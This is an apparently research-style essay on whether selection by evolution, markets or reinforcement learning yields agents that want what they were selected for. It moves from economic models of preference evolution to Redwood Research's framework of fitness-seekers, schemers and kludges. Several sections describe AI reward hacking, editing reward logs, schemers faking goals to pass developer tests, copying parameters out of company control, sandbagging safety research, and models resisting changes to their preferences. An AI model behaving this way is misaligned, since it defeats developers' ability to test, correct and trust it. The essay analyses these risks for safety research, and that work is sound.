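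Better versions of the world-model theorems won't identify an agent's goal on their own. An agent that does well at enough different tasks has to learn the facts about its environment, whatever it wants, because those facts are the same for every agent there. But competent agents in the same environment can have different goals, so an agent's competence doesn't determine its goal.

The missing assumption would have to be about the learning process, such as which networks an algorithm tends to reach first. Some theorems do start from a learning process. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Linda Linsefors offered one about learning algorithms in environments where the outcome depends on both an agent's actions and the probabilities with which it chooses them. Wentworth agreed that it was a selection theorem, though Linsefors described it as a result about the algorithms' behavior.

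The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on minimax regret comes closer to the required form because, if some of the available levels have the coin elsewhere, it rules out an agent that only moves right. But its guarantee covers only levels available in training, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that wants the points. Economists who study how evolution shapes preferences have proved theorems that more directly address what agents want.

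## When does selection produce agents that want what they were selected for?

Natural selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, yet people also want food, sex, prestige and a pleasant view. To explain this, some economists have built models in which every creature inherits a utility function and acts to maximize it, and utility functions that lead to more offspring become more common. Fitness, meaning the expected number of descendants, has the same role in these models as reward has in training, so we can ask when selection for fitness produces a creature that wants only descendants.

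### Two creatures and two foods

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example in which a creature must choose between two foods. The better food leads to one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. The worse food has these probabilities reversed, so it averages 4/3. A creature that wants offspring but doesn't know which food is better tries each once and commits to the one that led to more offspring, picking at random if they tie. The better food leads to more offspring with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the creature ends up with it with probability 4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3.

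Now suppose one of the foods is sweet, and a second creature simply wants sweet food. Sweetness may or may not indicate that a food has more calories and is therefore better. The table shows the average number of offspring each creature has, excluding offspring from the trials.

| Creature | Sweet food is better everywhere | Sweet food is better in half of all places | Sweet food is worse everywhere |
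|---|---|---|---|
| Wants sweet food | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Wants offspring, tries each food once | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Wants offspring, knows which food is better | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Where sweetness reliably predicts calories, the creature that wants sweet food out-reproduces the one that experiments by about 7 percent per generation, so it has roughly four times as many descendants after 20 generations. Where sweetness doesn't predict calories, the creature that wants sweet food falls behind. The creature that experiments does better exactly when its trials identify the better food more often than sweetness does. With one trial of each food, this happens when sweetness is right less than two thirds of the time.

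More trials improve the creature's accuracy, but slowly. To be right 95 percent of the time, it would have to try each food 12 times, and by then it would have had about 36 offspring. Robson's survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) calls this a small sample problem. A taste for the right food avoids the problem by relying on the experience of many ancestors instead of the creature's own.

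The creature that wants offspring could also make up the difference by knowing which food has more calories and that calories lead to offspring. Even knowing how reliable sweetness is would help. If the sweet food is the better one 70 percent of the time, the creature should choose it unless its trials favor the other food, and it will then choose correctly 76 percent of the time. If the sweet food is better more than 80 percent of the time, one trial of each food is too little evidence to justify choosing the other. The creature will then always eat the sweet food, and an observer couldn't distinguish it from the creature that likes sweetness for its own sake.

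### Desires that make up for missing knowledge

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, prove a more general result. An agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success could mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent doesn't observe these probabilities, but it receives signals of them and uses these to form an estimate, δ, of p − q. It gets a utility of 1 from success and a separate utility of y from accepting, so it accepts when y + δ is positive. If y is zero, the agent cares only about success.

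Selection favors the y that makes success most likely, which satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p-q \mid \delta=-y\,]=0.$$

In words, the agent should be indifferent exactly when the two choices are equally good on average. So y = 0 is best only if the agent's estimates are right on average whenever it thinks the choices are equally good. An agent that processes its information perfectly meets this condition. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent that processes its information imperfectly will almost always do better with some desire for the act itself.

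In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of q is a random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information. The best y is then 1/3. We can work out what this desire is worth:

- An agent that cares only about success succeeds 50 percent of the time.
- An agent that also has the best desire to accept succeeds 52.5 percent of the time.
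- An agent that knows q is 1/3 and cares only about success succeeds 55.6 percent of the time.

If the second agent learned the true q but kept its desire, it would accept every option and succeed only 50 percent of the time. So a desire that helps an ignorant agent can hurt a well-informed one, and selection would then disfavor that desire.

The result depends on the assumption that evolution can't simply correct the agent's beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption by comparing two kinds of mutation. A mutation can easily make a creature's taste for carrots slightly stronger, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require searching vastly more possibilities.

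They also explain some preferences that look irrational. An agent may misjudge the value of food in front of it differently from the value of food it would have to hunt, so selection can favor desires that depend on what is in sight. Someone may then prefer having no cashews on the table to eating them, and prefer eating them to looking at them without eating. Such a person would pay to have the bowl taken away. A fixed ranking of snacks can't explain this, but a utility function that also covers temptation can.

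### How strong should the other desires be?

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, let two sources of information guide an action x. Past selection has built in a signal s about the best action, and the creature observes a local signal t. The errors in these signals have variances v_s and v_t. If fitness y falls with the square of the distance between x and the best action, the following utility function leads to the best possible choice:

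$$U = y-\frac{v_t}{v_s}(x-s)^2.$$

The creature wants fitness, but it also wants to stay near s. If the inherited signal is four times as precise as the local one, the desire to stay near s has a weight of 4, and the creature chooses an action four fifths of the way from t to s. If the local signal is perfect, that weight is zero and the creature wants only fitness.

Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Polar bears frighten hikers more than rivers do, even though rivers are more dangerous overall. An inborn fear of bears serves hikers well because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. But whether to cross a river depends on local conditions, which the hiker can judge.

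A creature that knew both signals could choose optimally by wanting fitness, but Rayo and Robson point out that a creature with a built-in response to every possible local signal would choose equally well. With full information, then, wanting fitness is one of several optimal designs. Rayo and Robson set the built-in responses aside because an animal that can draw inferences is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions.

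### When selection does determine a utility function

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, comes close to a selection theorem about goals. An individual repeatedly chooses between options that yield rates of consumption with unknown probabilities, and each rate of consumption produces an expected rate of offspring. Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities is optimal if the individual assigns each rate of consumption a utility equal to the expected rate of offspring it produces. Conversely, an individual following any rule that is optimal for every distribution must act as if they used this utility function.

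Suppose one meal a day leads to 1 offspring on average, two meals to 1.8 and three meals to 2. A rule that is optimal everywhere must prefer a steady two meals to an even chance of one or three, since the gamble averages only 1.5 offspring. Selection across enough gambles determines the whole function, up to rescaling.

The resulting creature acts like a fitness maximizer even if it has never thought about offspring. This is the weaker form of the claim that agents want what selection favors, and it holds only while meals keep leading to offspring at the same rates. Varying the gambles doesn't test what the creature would do if those rates changed. Contraception changed the rate at which sex leads to offspring, and Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the mechanism they describe may no longer be optimal in modern conditions.

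These models show which utility functions would do best, but not whether evolution produced them. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behavior.

### When others can see what an agent wants

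So far each creature has faced only its surroundings. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, study creatures that meet in pairs and play a game. Their preferences determine how they play, and the results of the game determine their fitness. The outcome of selection depends on whether the creatures can observe each other's preferences.

Suppose two creatures each gain 3 units of fitness if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. A creature that wants only its own fitness always defects. Another type likes to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. If preferences are visible, two creatures of this second type can recognize each other and gain 3 each, while both creatures in any pair that includes a fitness maximizer gain 1, so the second type spreads even though it doesn't want fitness.

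If preferences are hidden, a fitness maximizer can enter a population of cooperators and gain 4 from each meeting. Dekel and colleagues proved that stable outcomes must be efficient when preferences are observable. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, meaning that neither player could gain fitness by changing only its own action. In this example, that means both creatures defect.

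An inefficient equilibrium can become unstable if players have even a small chance of observing each other's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on players receiving an informative signal of those preferences. If the signal reveals almost nothing, every strict Nash equilibrium (one where a player who changed only their own action would lose fitness) remains stable, however often players see the signal.

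Agents may also evolve to deceive each other about what they want. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) finds that, under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the example the gain is 1, so cooperation survives only if the effective cost of deception is greater than 1. When agents choose their partners, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selection need not favor either purely selfish or purely efficient preferences. If agents have incomplete information, the preferences that keep their advantage combine efficiency with favoritism toward one's own group.

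A coding agent that faces only a test program has no partner who responds to its goals. These results matter more if developers decide which version of a system to keep by inspecting each version's goals. Selection then favors systems that appear to have the right goals, and how often they actually have them depends on how hard those goals are to fake.

### Who survives in a market?

Markets select for wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study which traders keep consuming in the long run and which eventually vanish. They assume that traders maximize expected utility and that markets are complete, so that traders can insure against every event. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they work through the case where the same probabilities apply in every period. Each trader has a survival index,

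$$\log\beta_i-\sum_s \rho_s\log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s},$$

where β is the trader's discount factor, ρ_s is the true probability of event s and ρ^i_s is the trader's estimate of it. The sum measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes.

Suppose an event has a probability of 50 percent. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of −0.051. Another thinks the probability is 60 percent but has a discount factor of 0.98, which gives an index of −0.041. The better-informed trader vanishes because the other is more patient and saves more. If their discount factors were equal, the less accurate trader would vanish instead.

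The index leaves out how much a trader enjoys different levels of consumption. Blume and Easley prove that this enjoyment doesn't affect survival, provided that the total amount available to consume stays within bounds and each trader's utility function meets some standard conditions. None of these traders wants wealth for its own sake. Selection for wealth favors accurate beliefs and patience, but doesn't select among the traders' other preferences.

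If markets are incomplete, even accurate beliefs may not help traders survive. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how overoptimistic traders can push an asset's price so high that rational traders prefer to consume now and save less. Saving less is the best choice by the rational traders' own standards, but it eventually drives them out of the market.

The same survey reports a result by Dutta and Radner. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that its reserves never exceed a certain level, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Other policies give a firm a chance of surviving forever, so after a long time practically all surviving firms may be ones that didn't maximize profits. The economist Armen Alchian had warned in 1950 that competition favors the best of the firms that exist, even if none of them does as well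 as it could.

### The evolution analogy

Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the argument that selecting for reward produces reward maximizers. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that maximize it, so we can't generally infer that selecting agents for X produces agents that optimize X. Turner adds that even if training did produce reward maximizers, the argument from selection would be too weak to establish it.

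Christiano agreed in the comments that people don't effectively maximize their genetic fitness. But he thought that they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger.

The models fit both observations. Rayo and Robson's utility function includes offspring along with other desires, so we should expect creatures with imperfect information to want both children and food. People also give up expected offspring for other goods. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which fertility fell while incomes rose.

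Christiano's prediction is plausible too. People now know how conception works, and contraception has made sex less likely to lead to children, so a direct desire for children probably increases reproductive success more than it used to. But a dislike of contraceptives would also increase it, and a greater fondness for babies might too. Further selection could therefore make people have more children without making them want fitness for its own sake.

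Turner's counterexample refutes the rule that selection always produces agents that want what they were selected for. It is weaker evidence about what AI training will produce, because the conditions that kept evolution from producing fitness maximizers may not hold in training.

### How training differs from evolution

The biggest difference between human evolution and AI training is how much information the agent has about what is being selected for. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and saw only a few offspring each. A language model already has information about graders when reinforcement learning begins, and a coding agent can often run the tests itself. Such systems may therefore be able to judge what will earn reward without a built-in preference for tidy code or careful checking. By Samuelson and Swinkels's result, these preferences become a handicap if they lead a well-informed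 agent to misjudge close cases. This makes reward a more likely goal than human evolution would suggest.

But the agent needs this information when it acts. An agent that sees test results but not its reward is well placed to pursue passing tests, but it has much the same small-sample problem with reward as the creature that counted offspring.

The variety of environments matters in the same way as the reliability of sweetness. In the earlier example, 2 percent of tasks had faulty tests. If those tests reject working code and accept only some other program, an agent that always writes working code passes 98 percent of the time. A reward-seeker that guesses what the grader wants earns more only if its guesses are right more often than that. They probably will be if it can run the tests. If it can't, its best policy may be to write working code every time, and the two agents then earn the same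 reward. Developers can make environments more varied than our ancestors' were, but varied tasks whose tests are all sound are like Robson's gambles, which never change how meals lead to offspring.

Training also acts on the mind more directly than evolution does. Evolution changes genes, which influence how a brain develops, and the brain then learns for a lifetime from experiences that the genes don't record. Gradient descent changes the parameters that produce the system's actions, and can do so after every batch of attempts. It can therefore remove a counterproductive desire much faster than evolution could. It can also install knowledge along with desires, while Samuelson and Swinkels assume that evolution can't install detailed knowledge.

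But direct changes can just as easily build in the right response to each situation. Rayo and Robson doubted that an animal could store such an immense list of responses, but a large network can store a great many. So gradient descent could improve a system's habits in cases where evolution would have had to rely on a desire.

The analogy may mislead in another way. Samuelson and Swinkels compare desires for success with desires for an act that may lead to it, and the other models of a creature facing its surroundings are similar. None of them includes a creature that has offspring only because it has worked out that offspring will serve an unrelated purpose. That omission is reasonable for most of evolutionary history, since very few animals could have made such a plan. But a coding agent with a distant aim would earn its reward by making this kind of plan.

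## Which motivations earn the most reward in training?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* places agents with a distant aim and their competitors in one causal diagram. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research developed the model in December 2025, mostly by repackaging existing arguments about what reinforcement learning favors.

### From an action to influence in deployment

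In this model, training selects cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a system that affect what it does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the system would act differently without it, and training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions the system believes will lead to a particular result, which can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening bracket.

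For the coding agent, the diagram is a chain with one fork:

1. The agent's actions determine how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives.
2. The tests and the score together determine the reward.
3. The reward strengthens the patterns that produced the actions, so those patterns have more influence when the company deploys the agent.
4. Influence in deployment leads to later consequences, such as long-term power or a world with more paperclips.

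We can find out how strongly training selects a motivation by working out what an agent with that motivation would do and following the arrows to step 3. Often it is enough to know whether what the agent wants comes before or after that step. If it comes before, as reward does, getting it increases the motivation's influence. A competent agent that wants something after step 3 will first secure influence as a means of getting it. Mallen and Shlegeris summarize this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for."

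A motivation to pursue something correlated with reward earns high reward only if the correlation still holds when the agent pursues it. Suppose the agent wants a high number in a log file that records the reward. As long as passing tests is the best way to raise that number, this motivation earns as much reward as wanting the reward itself. Once the agent can edit the log, it may do so instead of passing the tests. The reward used to update the agent then stays low, and training stops favoring the motivation.

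*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result about training that maximizes reward but penalizes departures from the starting model. At the optimum, a behavior has become more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(βr) among the starting model's outputs, where r is the reward and β is the weight on reward relative to the penalty. Because e^(βr) grows exponentially with reward, a behavior with low average reward can still become more common if a few rare outputs that show it earn extremely high reward.

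The motivation that developers intend usually isn't among those that earn the most reward. An agent that wants to follow instructions loses reward on tests that reward ignoring them. Developers can fix the tests, or they can change the training instructions so that the rewarded behavior counts as following them, which is called inoculation prompting. For example, an agent told that it may pass the tests by any means can exploit a faulty test and still be following instructions. Training might also preserve the intended motivation but distort the agent's beliefs. An agent that loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer might come to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers.

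### Three families that tie for first

If the diagram is complete, three families of motivation can earn the maximum reward. Developers could tell them apart by truthfully offering the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Family | What the agent wants | Likely response to an honest test | Likely behavior after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, influence in deployment, or something that closely causes them | Takes the reward if it wants reward, declines if it wants influence | Keeps doing what training would reinforce |
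| Schemers | A later consequence of having influence | Declines, to avoid detection | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Kludges | Many narrow things that together earn the maximum reward | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses "fitness" to mean influence in deployment, by analogy with biology. It distinguishes an agent that wants reward for the whole episode from one that wants only the return on its current action (the discounted sum of the rewards that follow). The two behave alike when a language model gets a single reward at the end of a run, but they can behave differently if developers reward individual actions separately. The second agent would find it harder to take over because it could do very little with a single action.

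Section 1 asked what an agent that wants reward would do once no grader is running. If developers continue training it during deployment, it can still pursue reward. Otherwise, it may act on the possibility that it is still in training, however unlikely that seems. An agent with this habit does better in training than one that slacks off whenever it wrongly believes it has been deployed. The advantage is small, though, if nothing in training looks as much like deployment as real deployment does.

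An agent that wants reward may also be useful for catching misbehavior. If developers assign it to monitor another copy of itself, it has little reason to cover for the copy, because it cares only about its own reward. An agent that wants influence is a less reliable monitor, since it might expect developers to withdraw both copies if it reports the other.

Schemers are the most worrying family because long-term power is useful for almost any long-term goal. But they may earn slightly less than the maximum reward. A schemer might give up some influence to copy its parameters out of the company's control or to do deliberately poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity. A schemer doesn't need to have the same goal in every context. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others.

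A kludge can contain motives that matter only in certain situations, including habits and rules that aren't about consequences. Anthropic researchers produced a model that was motivated to exploit its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and a co-author, 2026) describes models that follow a visible payoff and return to safe behavior when the payoff is hidden. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculatively attributes much of the bad behavior of models in early 2026 to a kludge combined with a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success.

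A kludge of narrow motives can fail to earn reward in a new environment. Suppose the coding agent has one motive for Python tests and another for the reward model, and is then given a task with a different kind of grader. If it can work out what would earn reward there, but none of its narrow motives leads it to do so, training will strengthen a more general motive. But if developers only use a handful of graders, one motive for each is enough.

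### What breaks the tie

All three families can earn the same reward, so the result depends on which one the learning process tends to produce. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, with success in training as the evidence for a motivation and the other influences as the prior. Real training stops well short of perfection, so it can produce a motivation that has a strong prior but earns somewhat less than the maximum reward.

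Pretraining is one source of such a prior. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers an agent that chooses among several options, each controlled by one parameter. The expected update to an option is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the agent's average. Suppose the coding agent wants working code in 10 percent of its attempts and a high score in 5 percent. Attempts with either motive always earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The agent's average reward is 0.15, so the first updates are

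$$0.10\times0.85=0.085\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.05\times0.85=0.0425.$$

The two motives earn the same reward, but the more common one grows faster. By the time 99 percent of attempts succeed, the agent wants working code in about 95 percent of attempts and a high score in about 4 percent. If the starting frequencies were reversed, the result would be too, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the rewards alone.

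*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Among equally good options, the one with the highest initial probability comes to dominate. Chance also matters in real runs because each update uses a limited sample of attempts, so two runs that start with both motives equally common can end with different motives.

A motive's head start is less likely to last when another motive earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and hacks earn 1. An agent that rarely hacks at first learns to make honest attempts, but with enough training it shifts sharply toward hacking.

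A learning process may also favor simple solutions. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies everywhere, which may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of narrow motives. But a goal that is simple to state doesn't necessarily make for a simple network, because the network must also be able to pursue it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that with limited data, learning can prefer a simpler policy to the optimal one. Simplicity could therefore favor a motivation outside the three families.

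Pressure for speed favors kludges, because a habit specific to one situation requires no reasoning about reward. Of the other two families, it favors fitness-seekers, which don't need to reason from a distant aim back to the current task. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a penalty on long answers makes speed part of the reward. But a network's fixed number of layers also limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before each word, whatever the reward is.

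Schemers may also lose their original goals. During training, a schemer may never need to do anything except pursue reward, so it never uses the circuitry for abandoning reward in favor of something better. If unused circuitry decays, the schemer becomes a reward-seeker. Something similar could happen to an agent that wants influence and always gets it by earning reward.

### Does the number of possible goals matter?

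A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas only a few goals are close to reward. In his report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith gives the argument that because "more" schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, we should expect training to select a schemer, other things being equal.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* responds with a parody. By the same reasoning, neural networks should always memorize their training data and fail on anything new, since far more functions do that than generalize correctly. For example, there are about a million (2²⁰) ways to answer 20 new yes-or-no questions, and only one is entirely right. Yet trained networks often answer new questions well, because their learning process doesn't pick at random among all the functions that fit the data.

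This objection seems decisive against an argument that only counts possible schemers. Their number matters only if we know how much probability the learning process gives to each, and a million goals can have less total probability than one. A commenter on the behavioral selection model made the same point, that counting arguments are invalid unless they include a claim about the network's prior. Someone who doesn't know what the learning process favors can still reasonably take the variety of scheming goals as a reason not to dismiss scheming.

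### What repeated testing selects for

Companies test their models before deploying them, and often change the training if they don't like the results. This testing adds a second selection process, which can conflict with selection by reward during training. An agent that wants reward may do very well in training and then fail an honest test, because it takes the reward even though it knows developers will respond by trying to remove its tendency to do so.

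Suppose a company has 100 candidate agents, of which 60 want reward, 10 are schemers and 30 have the intended motivation. Its tests screen out 90 percent of the agents that want reward, 20 percent of the schemers and none of the rest. This leaves 6 agents that want reward, 8 schemers and 30 agents with the intended motivation. Testing has raised the share with the intended motivation from 30 to about 68 percent, but schemers now outnumber the agents that want reward.

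Training an agent on the tests until it passes is riskier than discarding the agents that fail. The agent may learn to disbelieve offers of reward, or to want influence instead of reward, and an agent that wants influence has a strong reason to keep passing. Redwood Research describes how a company in a race must then choose between deploying a model with visible faults, training away the warning signs, and falling behind. Checking an agent's internal computations might help, since an agent probably has less control over them than over its behavior.

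Honest tests are also hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports that in nearly any interaction, the model it studies reasons at length about what the environment is really for. Some of this reasoning is about what the developers want the model to think they want. If an agent like this turns down a reward, it may want influence, or it may doubt the offer.

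### What the model leaves out

When the forum LessWrong featured the essay, the curator objected that the model doesn't cover reflection, which may be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. In May 2026, Mallen agreed that this was an important omission and wrote that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations.

An agent that reflects on its values could undo a tie-breaker that favored reward. Suppose it mostly wants immediate reward but also has a slight preference about the distant future. Redwood Research suggests that the slight preference may win out on reflection, because caring about the future gives the agent much more reason to preserve that preference than it has to preserve its desire for immediate reward. Reward is also hard to define outside training. An agent that gained full control of the reward process would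 have to decide what counts as reward before it could want more of it.

The diagram also treats selection as a single event, although each update depends on the patterns left by earlier updates. If the coding agent gets caught exploiting a test early on, it may never try a subtler exploit that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model would help little if accidents like this largely determine an agent's motivations.

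### When does thinking about reward spread?

Whether one general motive beats many narrow ones depends partly on how fast each spreads. *Physics of RL*, an essay published in March 2026, studies this with a toy model. An agent either reasons about reward during an attempt or doesn't. If it does so with probability p, its expected reward is

$$J=p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L,$$

where s_R is its average reward when it reasons about reward and s_L is its average reward otherwise. The essay calls s_L the local skill, because the agent may have learned it for one kind of task only.

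Suppose p is 0.01, s_R is 0.8 and s_L is 0.5. The agent's expected reward is 0.008 + 0.495 = 0.503, though it would be 0.8 if the agent always reasoned about reward. Training can raise p, s_R or s_L. If a separate parameter controls each one, as in the earlier examples, and all three parameters learn at the same rate, the first updates are as follows.

| What changes | Expected update | Value at the start |
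|---|---|---|
| How often the agent reasons about reward | p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L) | 0.003 |
| Its skill when it does | p s_R(1 − s_R) | 0.0016 |
| Its local skill | (1 − p) s_L(1 − s_L) | 0.25 |

If both skills stayed fixed, the habit would again reach half of all attempts after about 360 steps of size 1. But the agent gets far more practice at its local skill, which improves about 80 times as fast as the habit spreads. After seven steps, its local skill s_L has passed 0.8, while the agent still reasons about reward in only 1 percent of its attempts. By then the habit has lost its advantage, and training slowly reduces it.

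Suppose the agent trains on 100 similar tasks at once. Any increase in its tendency to think about the grader in one task carries over fully to the other 99, as does any improvement in its skill at doing so. Its local skills don't transfer at all. The first update to the habit of thinking about the grader is then 0.3 instead of 0.003. After seven steps, the agent thinks about the grader in about 99 percent of its attempts and earns 0.99 when it does, while its local skills have only just reached 0.8.

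With 20 tasks, the habit of reasoning about reward peaks at about 1.3 percent before the local skills overtake it, so the threshold lies somewhere between 20 and 100 tasks. *Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity, which it defines as the smallest number of environments at which the trained agent reasons about reward more often than a chosen level.

The critical diversity is higher when the habit starts out rarer. In this example, early growth depends only on the number of tasks multiplied by p, so a habit that starts at 0.1 percent needs about ten times as many tasks as one that starts at 1 percent. The essay's plot of critical diversity against initial probability is likewise nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

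If local skills transferred as well as the habit does in this example, all three updates would grow by the same factor, and training on 100 tasks would end the same way as training on one. *Physics of RL* also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and similarity. In these simulations, diversity favored reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

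Real coding skills often transfer, since an agent that learns to read error messages can use that skill almost anywhere. A commenter suggested that arithmetic, for example, probably generalizes well without being reward-seeking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments with four games, each containing a loophole, in which learned exploits transferred only "in structured but limited ways."

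Habits can also spread to tasks where they reduce reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models must say whether an item is derivable, and they bluff when they call an underivable item derivable. Training on derivable items taught them to answer "derivable" more often, including on underivable items. In runs where the reward only modestly favored honesty, honest answers fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to between 94 and 98 percent.

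The toy model makes several other assumptions:

- Every attempt clearly does or doesn't involve reasoning about reward.
- The agent can eventually earn the maximum either way.
- Practice at one way of working doesn't improve the other.
- The effects of different tasks on one another simply add up.
- The agent trains on all the tasks in parallel.

According to the essay itself, the third assumption is probably unrealistic. If local skills also helped the agent reason about reward, reward-seeking would more easily earn the most reward. Another commenter wanted to account for how hard each skill is to learn, which could help or hurt reward-seeking.

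The toy model also has no penalty for departing from the starting model. If there were such a penalty, and reward had much more weight than the penalty but not infinitely more, the best policy would come close to reproducing the starting model's successful attempts in their original proportions. In 1,000 attempts, the starting model reasons about reward in 10 and succeeds in 8 of those, and it succeeds in 495 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 503 successes, or 1.6 percent, therefore involve reasoning about reward. Reasoning about reward can become dominant in the toy model because there is no penalty to keep the agent close to those proportions.

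*Physics of RL* proposes to test these ideas on small language models whose habits and skills researchers can set in advance. Researchers could train each model on single tasks, measure what transfers, then test whether a rarer habit needs more tasks to become dominant. Existing training runs would be much harder to interpret, though *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finds that a measure of reward-seeking rose during the training of OpenAI's o3.

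Even a confirmed threshold wouldn't distinguish between the first two families. *Physics of RL* counts an agent as a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. That includes a schemer that thinks about its grader in every attempt. Diverse training could make both kinds of agent more common, and the tie-breakers would still determine which one it produced.

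## What have tests of trained language models found?

A language model will choose between almost any two outcomes when asked, so researchers can test whether its preferences are coherent without offering it trades. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models this way, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two outcomes, labeled A and B, and required the model to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The order of the options can affect the answer, so the researchers asked each question repeatedly in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

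### How well does one utility function fit?

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for utilities that would explain all these choices at once. A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed random quantity with its own mean and variance. Let d be the mean utility of outcome x minus that of outcome y, and let s² be the sum of their variances. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

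$$\Phi(d/s),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and the mean utility of A is 1 higher than that of B, which is 1 higher than that of C. The model should choose A over B 84 percent of the time, B over C 84 percent of the time, and A over C 98 percent of the time. If it usually chooses C over A instead, no choice of utilities will fit its answers well.

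The fit improved steadily as models got larger, and cycles became rare. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle. Random choices between each pair of outcomes would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are circular.

Larger models also came closer to the expected utility formula, in that the utility they gave to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was nearer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to judge the probabilities, as with the possible winners of an election. In 20 short scenarios, the value larger models gave to a situation more closely matched the value of the outcomes it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. A linear formula applied to a model's internal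 activations could also predict its utilities, most accurately in the larger models.

These results support Bales's expectation that advanced systems will come closer to maximizing expected utility, at least when they answer survey questions.

### Values that nobody asked for

The fitted utilities included some that probably no developer wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. Larger models also chose against having their preferences reversed, especially their stronger ones.

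The utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause, since developers train on much the same text. If each model's utility function were its own training reward, the developers would have to be using very similar rewards. Their rewards might be somewhat similar, since they all reward helpful answers, but it is hard to see why any developer would reward a model for valuing lives differently by nationality.

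This is evidence that coherent preferences can come from something other than the reward. It doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that seeks a grader's approval could also acquire other preferences from pretraining, and few of the 500 outcomes would have put those preferences in conflict with getting approval.

### What the survey may overstate

Forcing a model to answer hides preferential gaps. A model that can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album still has to say A or B. If it always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives 50 percent, the same result as if it were indifferent. Thornley's test, which adds a dollar to one option, could distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues instead measured completeness by how decisive and consistent a model's answers were. Averaging can also hide some incoherence, since a model whose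 choice changes whenever the options are swapped can still have average preferences that fit a utility function quite well.

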